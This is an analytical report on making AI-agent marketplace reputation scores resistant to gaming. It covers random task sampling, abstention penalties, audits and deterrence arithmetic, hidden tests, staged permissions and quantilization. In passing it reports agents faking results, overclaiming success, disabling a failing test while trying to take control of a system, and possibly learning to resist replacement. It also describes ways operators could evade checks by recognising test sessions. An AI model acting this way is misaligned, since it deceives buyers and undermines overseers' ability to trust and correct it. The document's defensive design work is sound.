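A marketplace could assign a tenth of each agent's tasks at random from a common pool and calculate the agent's success rate from those tasks alone. Operators couldn't raise that rate by picking easy tasks, since every agent would face roughly the same mix. Nobody would need to label tasks or estimate their difficulty.

Random assignment sends some tasks to the wrong agent, but this may reduce successes only slightly. Assigning every task at random would lower A and B's best joint result from 160 successes in 200 tasks to 157.5, so assigning a tenth of them at random would lose about one success in every 800 tasks. The larger problem is that the score would depend on fewer tasks. With 40 random tasks, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and reducing it to 4 points would take about 400 tasks.

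The marketplace would have to count refusing a randomly assigned task as a failure, or operators could go back to choosing their agents' tasks. But this would punish a translation agent for refusing legal work, so the random tasks should come from the kinds of work that an agent offers. Operators would then have a reason to define their agents' specialities narrowly. They could also give the random tasks extra computing time if they could recognise them, so these tasks should be ordinary jobs with nothing to mark them as random.

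Ge and colleagues used results from 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified to compare random tasks with tasks chosen to reveal as much as possible about an agent's ability. After about 40 tasks, the two approaches were about equally accurate. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that choosing only the most informative tasks can do harm, because it tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar. It therefore divides the tasks into difficulty bands and takes a proportional number from each. Both studies concern sampling from a benchmark, where operators can't turn tasks down.

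### Allowing for short records

A Bayesian estimate combines an agent's record with the success rate the marketplace would expect of an agent it knew nothing about. If the marketplace counts that expectation as 8 successes in 10 earlier tasks, an agent with 20 successes in 20 tasks scores 28 in 30, or 93%. A lower confidence bound is more cautious, because it scores the agent at the bottom of a range of true success rates compatible with its record.

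| Record | Success rate | Bayesian estimate | Lower end of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks | None | 80% | 0% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 86% | 51% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 93% | 84% |
| 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 90% | 80% |
| 2,850 of 3,000 | 95% | 95% | 94% |

(The last column uses the Wilson formula, a common choice for success rates.)

The lower bound and the Bayesian estimate both rank the agent with 3,000 tasks first. The lower bound makes it harder for newcomers to find work, and the Bayesian estimate makes it easier for failed agents to return under new names. A lower starting figure would reduce that problem, but it would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

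The starting figure also needs the right weight. If 1,000 agents all have a true success rate of 80%, about a dozen will succeed on all of their first 20 tasks by chance, and they would still be listed at 93%. Ten imaginary tasks are too few when agents' success rates are this similar, but too many when the rates differ a lot. A marketplace could choose the number by measuring how much success rates vary among its established agents.

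Ge and colleagues tested a more informed starting estimate. They predicted each agent's ability from its language model and its scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model), using results from other agents that shared the model or the scaffold. Before an agent had done any tasks, this estimate was about as accurate as one based on ten random tasks and a vague starting assumption. Its average error was still large enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 69%. In a marketplace, such a score would also give operators a reason to claim that they use a better model than they do.

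Neither correction protects against a false record. If an operator buys 20 false successes for an agent that has succeeded at all 20 of its tasks, the Bayesian estimate rises from 93% to 96% and the lower bound from 84% to 91%.

### Making failure cost more than abstaining

A plain success rate gives an agent no credit for admitting that it can't do a task. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages language models to guess. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". Agents have the same incentive. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a database test in which an agent that guesses a missing record number correctly gets the same score as one that checks it first.

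Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

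AbbaBaba's score follows half of this rule, because its 3-point deduction for a lost dispute corresponds to a threshold of 75%. But it also deducts points for an abandoned job, whereas the rule deducts nothing when an agent stops and admits the problem.

A buyer could set the threshold based on the damage a failure would do. If a success is worth $100 and a failure does $300 of damage, the penalty should be 3 points and the threshold 75%. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the user and the application, but this is less of an obstacle for a buyer with one job.

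The score must cover every task offered, not just those attempted. Suppose the threshold is 75% and an agent has a 95% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and an 80% chance on each of 50 others. It can expect 50 points if it attempts them all and 40 if it declines the harder ones. But declining the harder ones raises its expected average per attempted task from 0.5 to 0.8, so a marketplace that published this average would reward the agent for declining work it should have done.

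The rule also depends on the checker's accuracy. If the checker passes half of all failures, an agent with a true 50% chance of success will appear to succeed 75% of the time, so a threshold that was meant to be 75% becomes 50%.

### Whether agents know when to stop

Kalai and colleagues suggest adding their rule to SWE-bench but didn't test it there. Researchers have tested similar rules mostly on questions with short answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale and points out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model's estimate of its own chance of success is accurate.

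Telling a model about the penalty may not be enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty far outweighed the possible reward. By contrast, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more often as the confidence threshold in its instructions rose. Without a stated threshold, it usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. Training might make models abstain more reliably, but a fixed penalty teaches only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes. An agent trained that way might suit buyers of routine work but abstain too rarely for buyers of risky work.

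Agents also have to recognise problems that appear halfway through a job. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline the other, which differs only by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

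The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that they couldn't book a replacement, then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that skill at judging when to abstain was largely independent of general ability at tasks. A marketplace could use such pairs as tests, but would need to keep writing new ones so that operators couldn't prepare for them.

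If abstaining carries no penalty, an agent can also give up too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two errors that coding agents make when something blocks their work. In one example, an agent that can't write to a file tries to gain control of the system, disables the failing test and stops only when its budget runs out. The opposite error is to hand the job back when a second attempt would have worked. A penalty for failure discourages the first error if someone notices the disabled test. An agent that makes the second error loses only the point it might have earned, even though the buyer has to start again.

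### Weighting by the value at stake

Under SwarmScore, an agent with fifty successful $1 jobs and one disputed $10,000 job has a 98% success rate on payments. If each job counted in proportion to its price, the rate would be 0.5%. An operator could then no longer build a good record from trivial jobs and keep it after failing a large one.

Weighting by price also stops an operator from increasing its volume by splitting jobs, because four $25 jobs count the same as one $100 job. Splitting can still raise the operator's success rate, though.

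A few large jobs can dominate a weighted score, which makes it less reliable. The weighted score for the 51 jobs above contains little more information than the result of a single job. Price is also an imperfect measure of what is at stake, since a $20 job may give an agent access to a company's whole customer database.

An operator can still trade with itself at higher prices. At a 10% fee, a fake $10,000 job would cost the operator $1,000 in fees, compared with 10 cents for a fake $1 job. The larger fee would deter many operators, but not one that expected to gain more than $1,000 from the record.

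*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to make self-dealing harder by considering who paid. Its ratings trace payments from sellers back to a network the buyer already trusts. One version uses maximum flow, the most that could pass through a network given the capacity of each link. Fake accounts that only pay each other add nothing to a rating, because no payments connect them to the trusted network.

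Ramji and colleagues at the payments company Circle tested the method with simulated attacks on the ratings shown to 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost an attacker the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. But the whole dataset contained only $6.1 million in 66 million payments, or about 9 cents each, so 20% could be a small sum. The ratings also show only that trusted buyers paid a seller, not that they were satisfied.

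### Waiting for later results

Some failures appear only after the work has passed the usual check. A marketplace could change a success to a failure if a software project reverts the agent's code within 90 days, or if a customer complains again about the same problem. Intercom does a small version of this by removing the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation.

Scoring jobs on their results after 90 days makes it less profitable to produce work that merely looks finished. However, an agent that does ten jobs a week will have done almost 130 by the time the marketplace has the first 90-day result. Its operator could collect the money from those jobs and abandon the agent's name. An improvement to an honest agent would also take three months to show in its score. The marketplace could publish a provisional score at once and correct it later, but buyers would still make their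 first decisions on the weaker evidence.

Later results also depend on other people. A project may revert good code because its plans have changed, or keep bad code because nobody has looked at it. If repeat complaints lower the score, an operator can make it harder to complain or treat each complaint as a new problem. Comparing similar jobs from many agents would help with changed plans, which should affect all agents about equally, but not with complaints that an operator has hidden.

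### One number or several

Dylan and colleagues improved a single agent and also built a team of three, in which one agent planned, one acted and one criticised. On the household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, so a ranking by success rate would put the team first. But a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 80% of the time, and the team made 1.8 times as many calls to the language model. A buyer who saw both the success rates and the number of calls would probably choose the single agent.

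Different measures can also favour different options. When Quinn and colleagues refined the generic instructions for their judging model, it ranked attempts at a shopping task more accurately, but its scores were slightly further from the true ones. A buyer who cared about only one of these properties could not see this trade-off in a single combined figure.

Combining measures can accidentally make one of them almost irrelevant. *RigorBench* (2026) scores coding agents partly on whether they give up on impossible tasks. Only 20 of its 100 tasks are impossible, and every agent gets a neutral 0.50 on the other 80. Scores on the 20 ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, but averaging over all 100 tasks shrinks that gap from 0.10 to 0.02.

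A combined rating may be uninformative even when a lot of money depends on it, as in Medicare Advantage. The government pays insurers with high star ratings bonuses worth about $16 billion in 2026. MedPAC expects 64% of members to be in plans that qualify, and concludes that the bonus programme doesn't give people meaningful information about the quality of care.

Several proposals would report agents' results separately. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) would rate agents on seven measures, including accuracy, safety, speed and cost. A rating from someone who had only inspected an agent would count half as much as one from someone who had used it. *AgentReputation* would keep separate records for each kind of work and each kind of check. A buyer could then require expert-checked security audits, and an agent known only for debugging could start with less important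 security jobs. The only evidence for this design is an invented example.

Separate measures make it harder to hide a weakness, but they give operators more figures to choose from when they advertise. If 20 equally good agents are ranked on seven unrelated measures, each has about a 30% chance of coming first on at least one by luck. A program that hires agents also needs a rule for combining the figures, even if the marketplace doesn't supply one. The program could set a minimum for each measure, so that speed can't make up for poor safety. Operators would then have little reason to do better than the minimum, and those whose agents fall just below it would have the strongest reason to cheat.

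## Audits, penalties and limits on what a score can buy

A better formula makes a score harder to game, but operators will still try if an inflated record earns them more than it costs. A marketplace can make gaming less profitable without changing the formula by rechecking a sample of finished work, fining operators it catches gaming the score, and reducing how much depends on a high score.

### When gaming stops paying

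Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to operators. Let G be what an operator gains by gaming a task, P the penalty for it, and *q* the chance that the marketplace catches it. If the marketplace does, the operator loses the gain and pays the penalty as well, so gaming brings in, on average,

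(1 − *q*) × G − *q* × P

This is no longer positive once *q* reaches G / (G + P).

If gaming a task gains an agent $10, and getting caught means losing that $10 and paying a $90 penalty, gaming stops being profitable when the chance of getting caught reaches 10%. If audits detect only half the gaming in the tasks they examine, the marketplace has to audit 20% of tasks to reach that threshold.

| Penalty on top of losing the $10 gain | Chance of getting caught that deters | Audit rate if audits catch half |
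|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | Not possible |
| $10 | 50% | 100% |
| $40 | 20% | 40% |
| $90 | 10% | 20% |
| $190 | 5% | 10% |

A marketplace that only refunds the buyer is in the first row. Gaming still pays there unless every case comes to light.

The table suggests that raising the penalty could save money on audits. Becker found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous punishment, because catching people costs money. But he noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too harsh. An arbitrator might similarly hesitate to charge $9,990 for a $10 offence. Becker also cited research on seven serious crimes in which the number of offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If operators behave the same way, rare audits with huge penalties will deter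 less than the formula predicts.

Heavy penalties also hurt honest operators when audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit wrongly finds gaming in 5% of the honest work it examines, and the operator pays the same $90. Because honest work now carries a risk too, the audit rate needed to deter gaming rises from 20% to 22%, and honest operators lose about $1 per job on average. Stricter auditors can make these losses much larger. The maintainers in METR's study turned down 32% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. If a marketplace treated every rejection of that kind as gaming, it would have to audit 47% of tasks, and honest operators would lose about $13.60 per job, which is more than an operator gains by gaming.

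Deterring all gaming may not be worthwhile. Becker sought to minimise the combined loss from offences, catching offenders and punishing them, which usually means tolerating some offences. A marketplace for $2 file conversions could reasonably audit very little.

### Penalties for an agent that can be replaced

The condition assumes that whoever faces the penalty weighs it against the gain. An operator can do this, but telling the agent about a penalty only adds text to its instructions. In Su's experiment, a message about a bonus and continued employment had no detectable effect on success. The penalty should therefore normally fall on the operator, who keeps the money from gaming and can change the agent's instructions, tools or model.

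Losing future work can be enough of a penalty to deter gaming. Su derives a condition for this for an agent choosing how much effort to make, but it also fits an operator deciding whether to game. If honest work earns an operator $4 per job and gaming earns $10, and the marketplace ends the relationship after the first gamed job, honest work is the better choice if the operator values each later job at 60% or more of the one before it. The 60% figure is optimistic because Su's proof assumes that low effort always ends the relationship. If only one gamed job in ten were detected, and the operator kept the pay for that job too, the figure would be about 94%.

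Su's simulation doesn't test the condition. Removing the agent's long-term relationship changed its return on computing cost by only 0.1%, apparently because the bonuses were already large enough to sustain effort without it.

An operator who can register a new agent for a few cents loses little when the marketplace bans the old one. The marketplace therefore needs something it can still take after the operator abandons the old agent's name, such as a deposit. The deposit has to be larger when the chance of getting caught is smaller. Deterring an operator from running off with a $7,500 advance would take a deposit of $67,500 if that chance is 10%, but only $7,500 if it is 50%. Better detection therefore helps small operators, who may be honest but unable to leave $67,500 with a marketplace.

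Destroying a forfeited deposit punishes the operator but leaves the buyer with the loss. Paying it to the buyer covers some of the loss but gives dishonest buyers a reason to report good work as bad. A marketplace could limit that incentive by paying the buyer only what the job cost and using the rest to fund audits.

Sometimes an operator doesn't know that its agent is faking test results. If a developer has trained a model on a weak checker, the model may fake results for every operator who uses it. Penalizing operators gives them a reason to test for this and to switch models, and the developer may then lose customers. But an operator with one agent is poorly equipped to find a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. A contract that lets operators recover the penalty from the developer would put more of the cost on the party that can fix the model.

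Making an agent's continued operation depend on its record creates another risk. Su warns that if continued operation is valuable to a capable agent, the agent may learn to protect it, for example by resisting replacement. Su's proposed safeguards include giving new agents few permissions and keeping it easy to reset an agent's history. Penalties can instead fall on the operator, which doesn't require the agent to value its own future.

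### Several checks on the same task

A marketplace can raise the chance of catching a false success by using several checks. Su calculates how much this can help. If check number *k* detects a false claim with probability *s*ₖ, and the checks fail independently, the probability that a false claim passes all of them is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

Three independent checks that each detect half of false claims let through 12.5% of them. If all three miss the same claims, they let through 50%, no better than one check. This could easily happen with three judging models that read the same transcript, since none of them would detect that a claimed booking is missing from the database. A test suite, a database lookup and a call to the customer are more likely to miss different claims.

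The number of checks also changes the penalty needed. With an 87.5% chance of detection, a penalty of one-seventh of the gain is enough to make gaming unprofitable. If the checks fail together, the penalty has to equal the gain.

Su presents 12.5% as an upper limit on the gaming rate, which the paper defines as the share of claimed successes that are false. The calculation doesn't support this. If an agent succeeds on 20% of 1,000 tasks and claims success on all of them, the three checks let through 100 of its 800 false claims. It then has 300 recorded successes, a third of them false. If the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks, the checks let through 25 of its 200 false claims, and about 3% of its 825 recorded successes are false. The 12.5% limits the share of false claims that pass the checks, but the share of recorded successes that are false also depends on how often the agent fails.

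Extra checks also reject more honest work. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest work, and one flag is enough for rejection, three independent checks reject about 14% of it. Requiring two flags would cut that to under 1%, but would let through half of the false claims instead of an eighth.

Su also simulated a system that combines checks, bonuses, graded permissions and a program that gives valuable tasks more computing power. Over 20 runs of 3,000 tasks each, the gaming rate was 0.333 with a fixed setup and 0.115 with the whole system. Both rates depend on formulas Su wrote for the simulation, including the one for how often an agent overclaims.

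Even within the simulation, the extra measures in the performance review account for almost none of the fall in the gaming rate. When Su replaced them with a single measure of success, the rate was 0.117. Most of the improvement seems to come from the agent having far fewer failures to misreport, as its real success rate rose from 54.4% to 81.1%. Under Su's definition of the gaming rate, the share of failures recorded as successes fell only from about 60% to 56%.

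Su treats the strength of each check as fixed but acknowledges that an agent may respond to the checks. An operator who knows what a check looks for can prepare for it, which is a reason to keep some checks hidden.

### Hidden tests and undisclosed measures

The second version of SwarmScore would test agents with prompts that the marketplace never publishes. These prompts test whether an agent refuses harmful requests, but the same method could test the quality of its work. Stone proposes a library of at least 50 prompts. Each test would run in a session that no buyer pays for and begin with three to five turns of realistic conversation. Every month the marketplace would retire the most-used tenth of the prompts and add 10 to 15 variants. It would also keep secret which language models judge the unclear answers.

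Testing of all an operator's agents would begin once they together reach 25 transactions or 50 browser sessions in 90 days, or once one of them takes a job worth $5,000. Counting by operator prevents someone from splitting work among many agent names to keep each one below the threshold.

Testing all of an operator's agents could also reveal the prompt library to them. The draft requires at least ten tests before an agent gets a safety score, so an operator with 20 agents would receive at least 200 tests. If the marketplace picked the prompt for each test at random from a library of 52, the number in the draft's sample certificate, the operator would see about 98% of the prompts after 200 tests. The monthly changes help, but a variant may closely resemble a prompt the operator has already seen. An operator who could recognise a test session might also give the agent stricter instructions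 for it.

To check work quality, a marketplace could mix jobs with known answers into ordinary ones. If an agent fakes its results on a tenth of its jobs, 20 planted jobs have about an 88% chance of including at least one fake. Someone has to write and pay for the planted jobs, which have to look like real orders. They suit spreadsheet tasks, which can have one correct answer, better than market research reports, which a person has to judge.

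Su suggests another kind of hidden evidence, a set of tasks whose results a company checks carefully but never uses to decide what the agent gets. If the agent's score rises while its results on these tasks don't improve, the score has probably become misleading. Nosko and Tadelis's measure of eBay sellers worked under similar conditions, because the sellers couldn't see it. But once a marketplace uses a hidden measure to choose agents, operators can start to work out what raises it by comparing agents that gain work with agents that lose it.

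The main objection to keeping tests secret is that it's unfair to people whose income depends on the result. An operator can't correct a fault it doesn't know about, or show that a test was wrong without seeing it. Hidden tests also partly conflict with a principle Stone lists in the first SwarmScore draft, that the formula is public and any marketplace can verify a score.

Scores can be miscalculated. In the second draft, a worked example gives an agent a safety score of 75 out of 100, but Stone's formula gives 89. The example divides by the number of tests instead of their combined weight. Anyone can find this mistake because the example is public, but an operator could find a similar one in a real score only by seeing the verdict and weight for every test.

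Stone includes some protections for operators. They would receive notice when testing begins, although the first draft had called the tests "covert". They could appeal a verdict to a human expert within seven days. The first appeal would be free, and later ones could cost $50 each. An agent with a low score would get feedback on the type of test it failed and 30 days to improve before it became less visible to buyers. People would also have to review the case before any public action against the agent.

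A marketplace can meet much of the objection by publishing the rule and hiding only which tasks it will check. Operators would then know what counts as gaming, how often audits happen and how to appeal.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit is of little use if the auditor would rather not find problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential have to submit yearly reports from private auditors. The plants chose and paid these auditors. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an auditing firm could stay with a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. For most plants, a proper audit would have cost more, so some auditors probably didn't take the measurements.

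Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 plants that required such an audit in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
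- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without telling anyone which ones beforehand.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

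Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut it most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had not acted on them.

Each plant got all four changes or none, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the payments for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

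Even so, the old system in Gujarat closely resembles a marketplace in which operators choose who certifies their agents. A certifier that fails too many agents will lose customers. The marketplace could instead assign certifiers and pay them from its fees. Rechecking their work need not cost much. If auditors examine 20% of tasks and someone repeats 20% of those audits, only 4% of tasks need the extra check. But a marketplace earns more when buyers trust its agents, so it may also have an incentive to avoid bad results. Having an outside body choose the auditors would remove this conflict, though someone would still have to fund that body.

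Auditors' pay also affects how much they look for problems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models one AI system that produces answers and another that decides whether to audit them. The auditor is rewarded for each bad answer it catches and penalized for every audit and every false alarm, so it will audit less when bad answers become rare. If an audit costs $2 and a catch earns $20, even a perfect auditor loses money once fewer than one answer in ten is bad. Rewarding only catches would therefore leave a steady amount of gaming. The Gujarat arrangement avoided this by paying for every audit and rewarding accuracy whether the findings were good or bad.

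### Permissions that a record can't earn

In the deterrence condition, audits raise *q*, the chance of catching an operator who games the score. A marketplace or company can also reduce *G*, the gain from gaming, by limiting the benefits of a good record.

One limit is to grant trust separately for each type of task or action. Su proposes five levels of permission for an agent. It starts with permission only to read files and messages, and can then earn the right to draft documents, to send messages, and to run code or call paid services. The highest level covers actions such as spending money, signing, deleting and contacting outsiders, and a person must approve each of these actions however good the agent's record is.

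Judging an agent separately in each category of task requires more evidence than judging it overall. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 80%, an agent's overall rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If those tasks are spread evenly over ten categories, the margin in each is about 18 points. Measuring every category as precisely as the overall rate would take ten times as many tasks. Requiring human approval permanently also takes time, and people who approve many harmless payments may stop reading the requests.

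### Limiting losses by past work

A marketplace could also limit the money an operator receives before delivery, based on the value of its past work. Suppose the limit is 10% of that value and the marketplace charges a 10% fee on each job. Fifty one-dollar deals would then allow an advance of $5, whereas under SwarmScore's escrow rule the same deals could allow an advance of thousands of dollars. An operator who wanted to steal $7,500 would need $75,000 of past work, and buying that work from itself would cost $7,500 in fees.

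In general, an operator can't profit from a fake record under this rule if the percentage it can receive in advance is no higher than the fee. The limit has to apply to all of the operator's unfinished jobs and agents together, or the operator could take ten advances at once. The marketplace also has to reduce the limit after a loss, or the operator could reuse the same record.

An honest newcomer gets almost no advance under such a rule, even if it needs money to pay for computing. It might have to borrow, or leave large jobs to established operators. The rule also limits only the advance, so an agent can still do other damage during a cheap job.

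### A minimum review rate

If unreviewed tasks count as successes, reviewing an agent less as its record improves can make that record look even better. A company can avoid cutting review too far by setting a minimum review rate for every agent, including the best.

The deterrence condition can be used to set the minimum audit rate. In the example with a $10 gain, a $90 penalty and audits that catch half of all gaming, the minimum is 20%. At 5%, the penalty would have to be $390. An agent that nobody is gaming still needs some review, because a model update or a change in its tools can make it worse. If it does 200 tasks a month and reviewers check 5%, they see ten. If its success rate falls to 80%, there is an 11% chance that they find no failures that month. With only 20 tasks a month, they would check one and have an 80% chance of finding no failures. The minimum should therefore include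 a number of tasks as well as a percentage.

In Su's simulation, removing the review checks lowered the total benefit by 8.7% once Su counted the bonuses paid for false claims. Removing them also raised the return on computing cost by 14%, so a manager trying to save money would have cut the checks if they had looked only at computing costs.

### Choosing at random among good agents

A buyer who always hires the agent with the highest score gives operators a strong reason to reach the top by any means. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance when optimising a proxy will start to do harm, and they conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how hard they optimise. Quantilization, an idea from AI safety research, is one way to set a limit without knowing where the harm starts. A quantilizer chooses at random from a top share of the options, such as the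 best-scoring tenth, instead of taking the option with the highest score.

Suppose a marketplace lists 1,000 agents, and the ten with the highest scores have gamed them. A buyer who hires the top agent will get one of those ten. A buyer who picks at random from the top 100 has a 10% chance of getting one, and a buyer who picks at random from the top 500 has a 2% chance. In general, if a share *b* of all agents have gamed their scores, a buyer who picks at random from the top share *t* has at most a *b*/*t* chance of hiring one of them, however high their scores are.

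Random choice also makes gaming less rewarding. If the top agent wins every job and each job earns its operator $1,000 in profit, reaching the top is worth $1,000 per job. With a $90 penalty, the chance of getting caught would have to be 92% to deter gaming. If the buyer chooses at random from a group of 100 agents, a place in the group is worth $10 per job on average, and a 10% chance of getting caught is enough.

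Choosing at random from the top 100 agents sometimes means passing over a better one. Suppose the top-scoring agent succeeds on 95% of jobs if its score is honest, honest agents in the top 100 average 90%, and agents that gamed their scores average 50%. If ten of the 100 gamed their scores, a random choice gives the buyer an 86% chance of success. Hiring the top agent is better if there is less than a 20% chance that it gamed its score. On a marketplace with good audits, choosing at random might therefore lower the buyer's chance of success.

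A fixed threshold, such as a score of at least 80, is simpler than a top tenth but can be easier to exploit. An operator whose agent has 79 points gains a lot from one more point, much as auditors in Gujarat had reason to report readings just below the limit. Operators can exploit either rule by registering copies of their agents. If the operators of the ten gamed agents registered 90 copies, the top tenth would contain 109 agents, 100 of them gamed, and the buyer's chance of hiring a gamed agent would be 92%. The marketplace could choose an operator at random first and then one of its agents, but this works only if it can tell which agents belong to the same operator.
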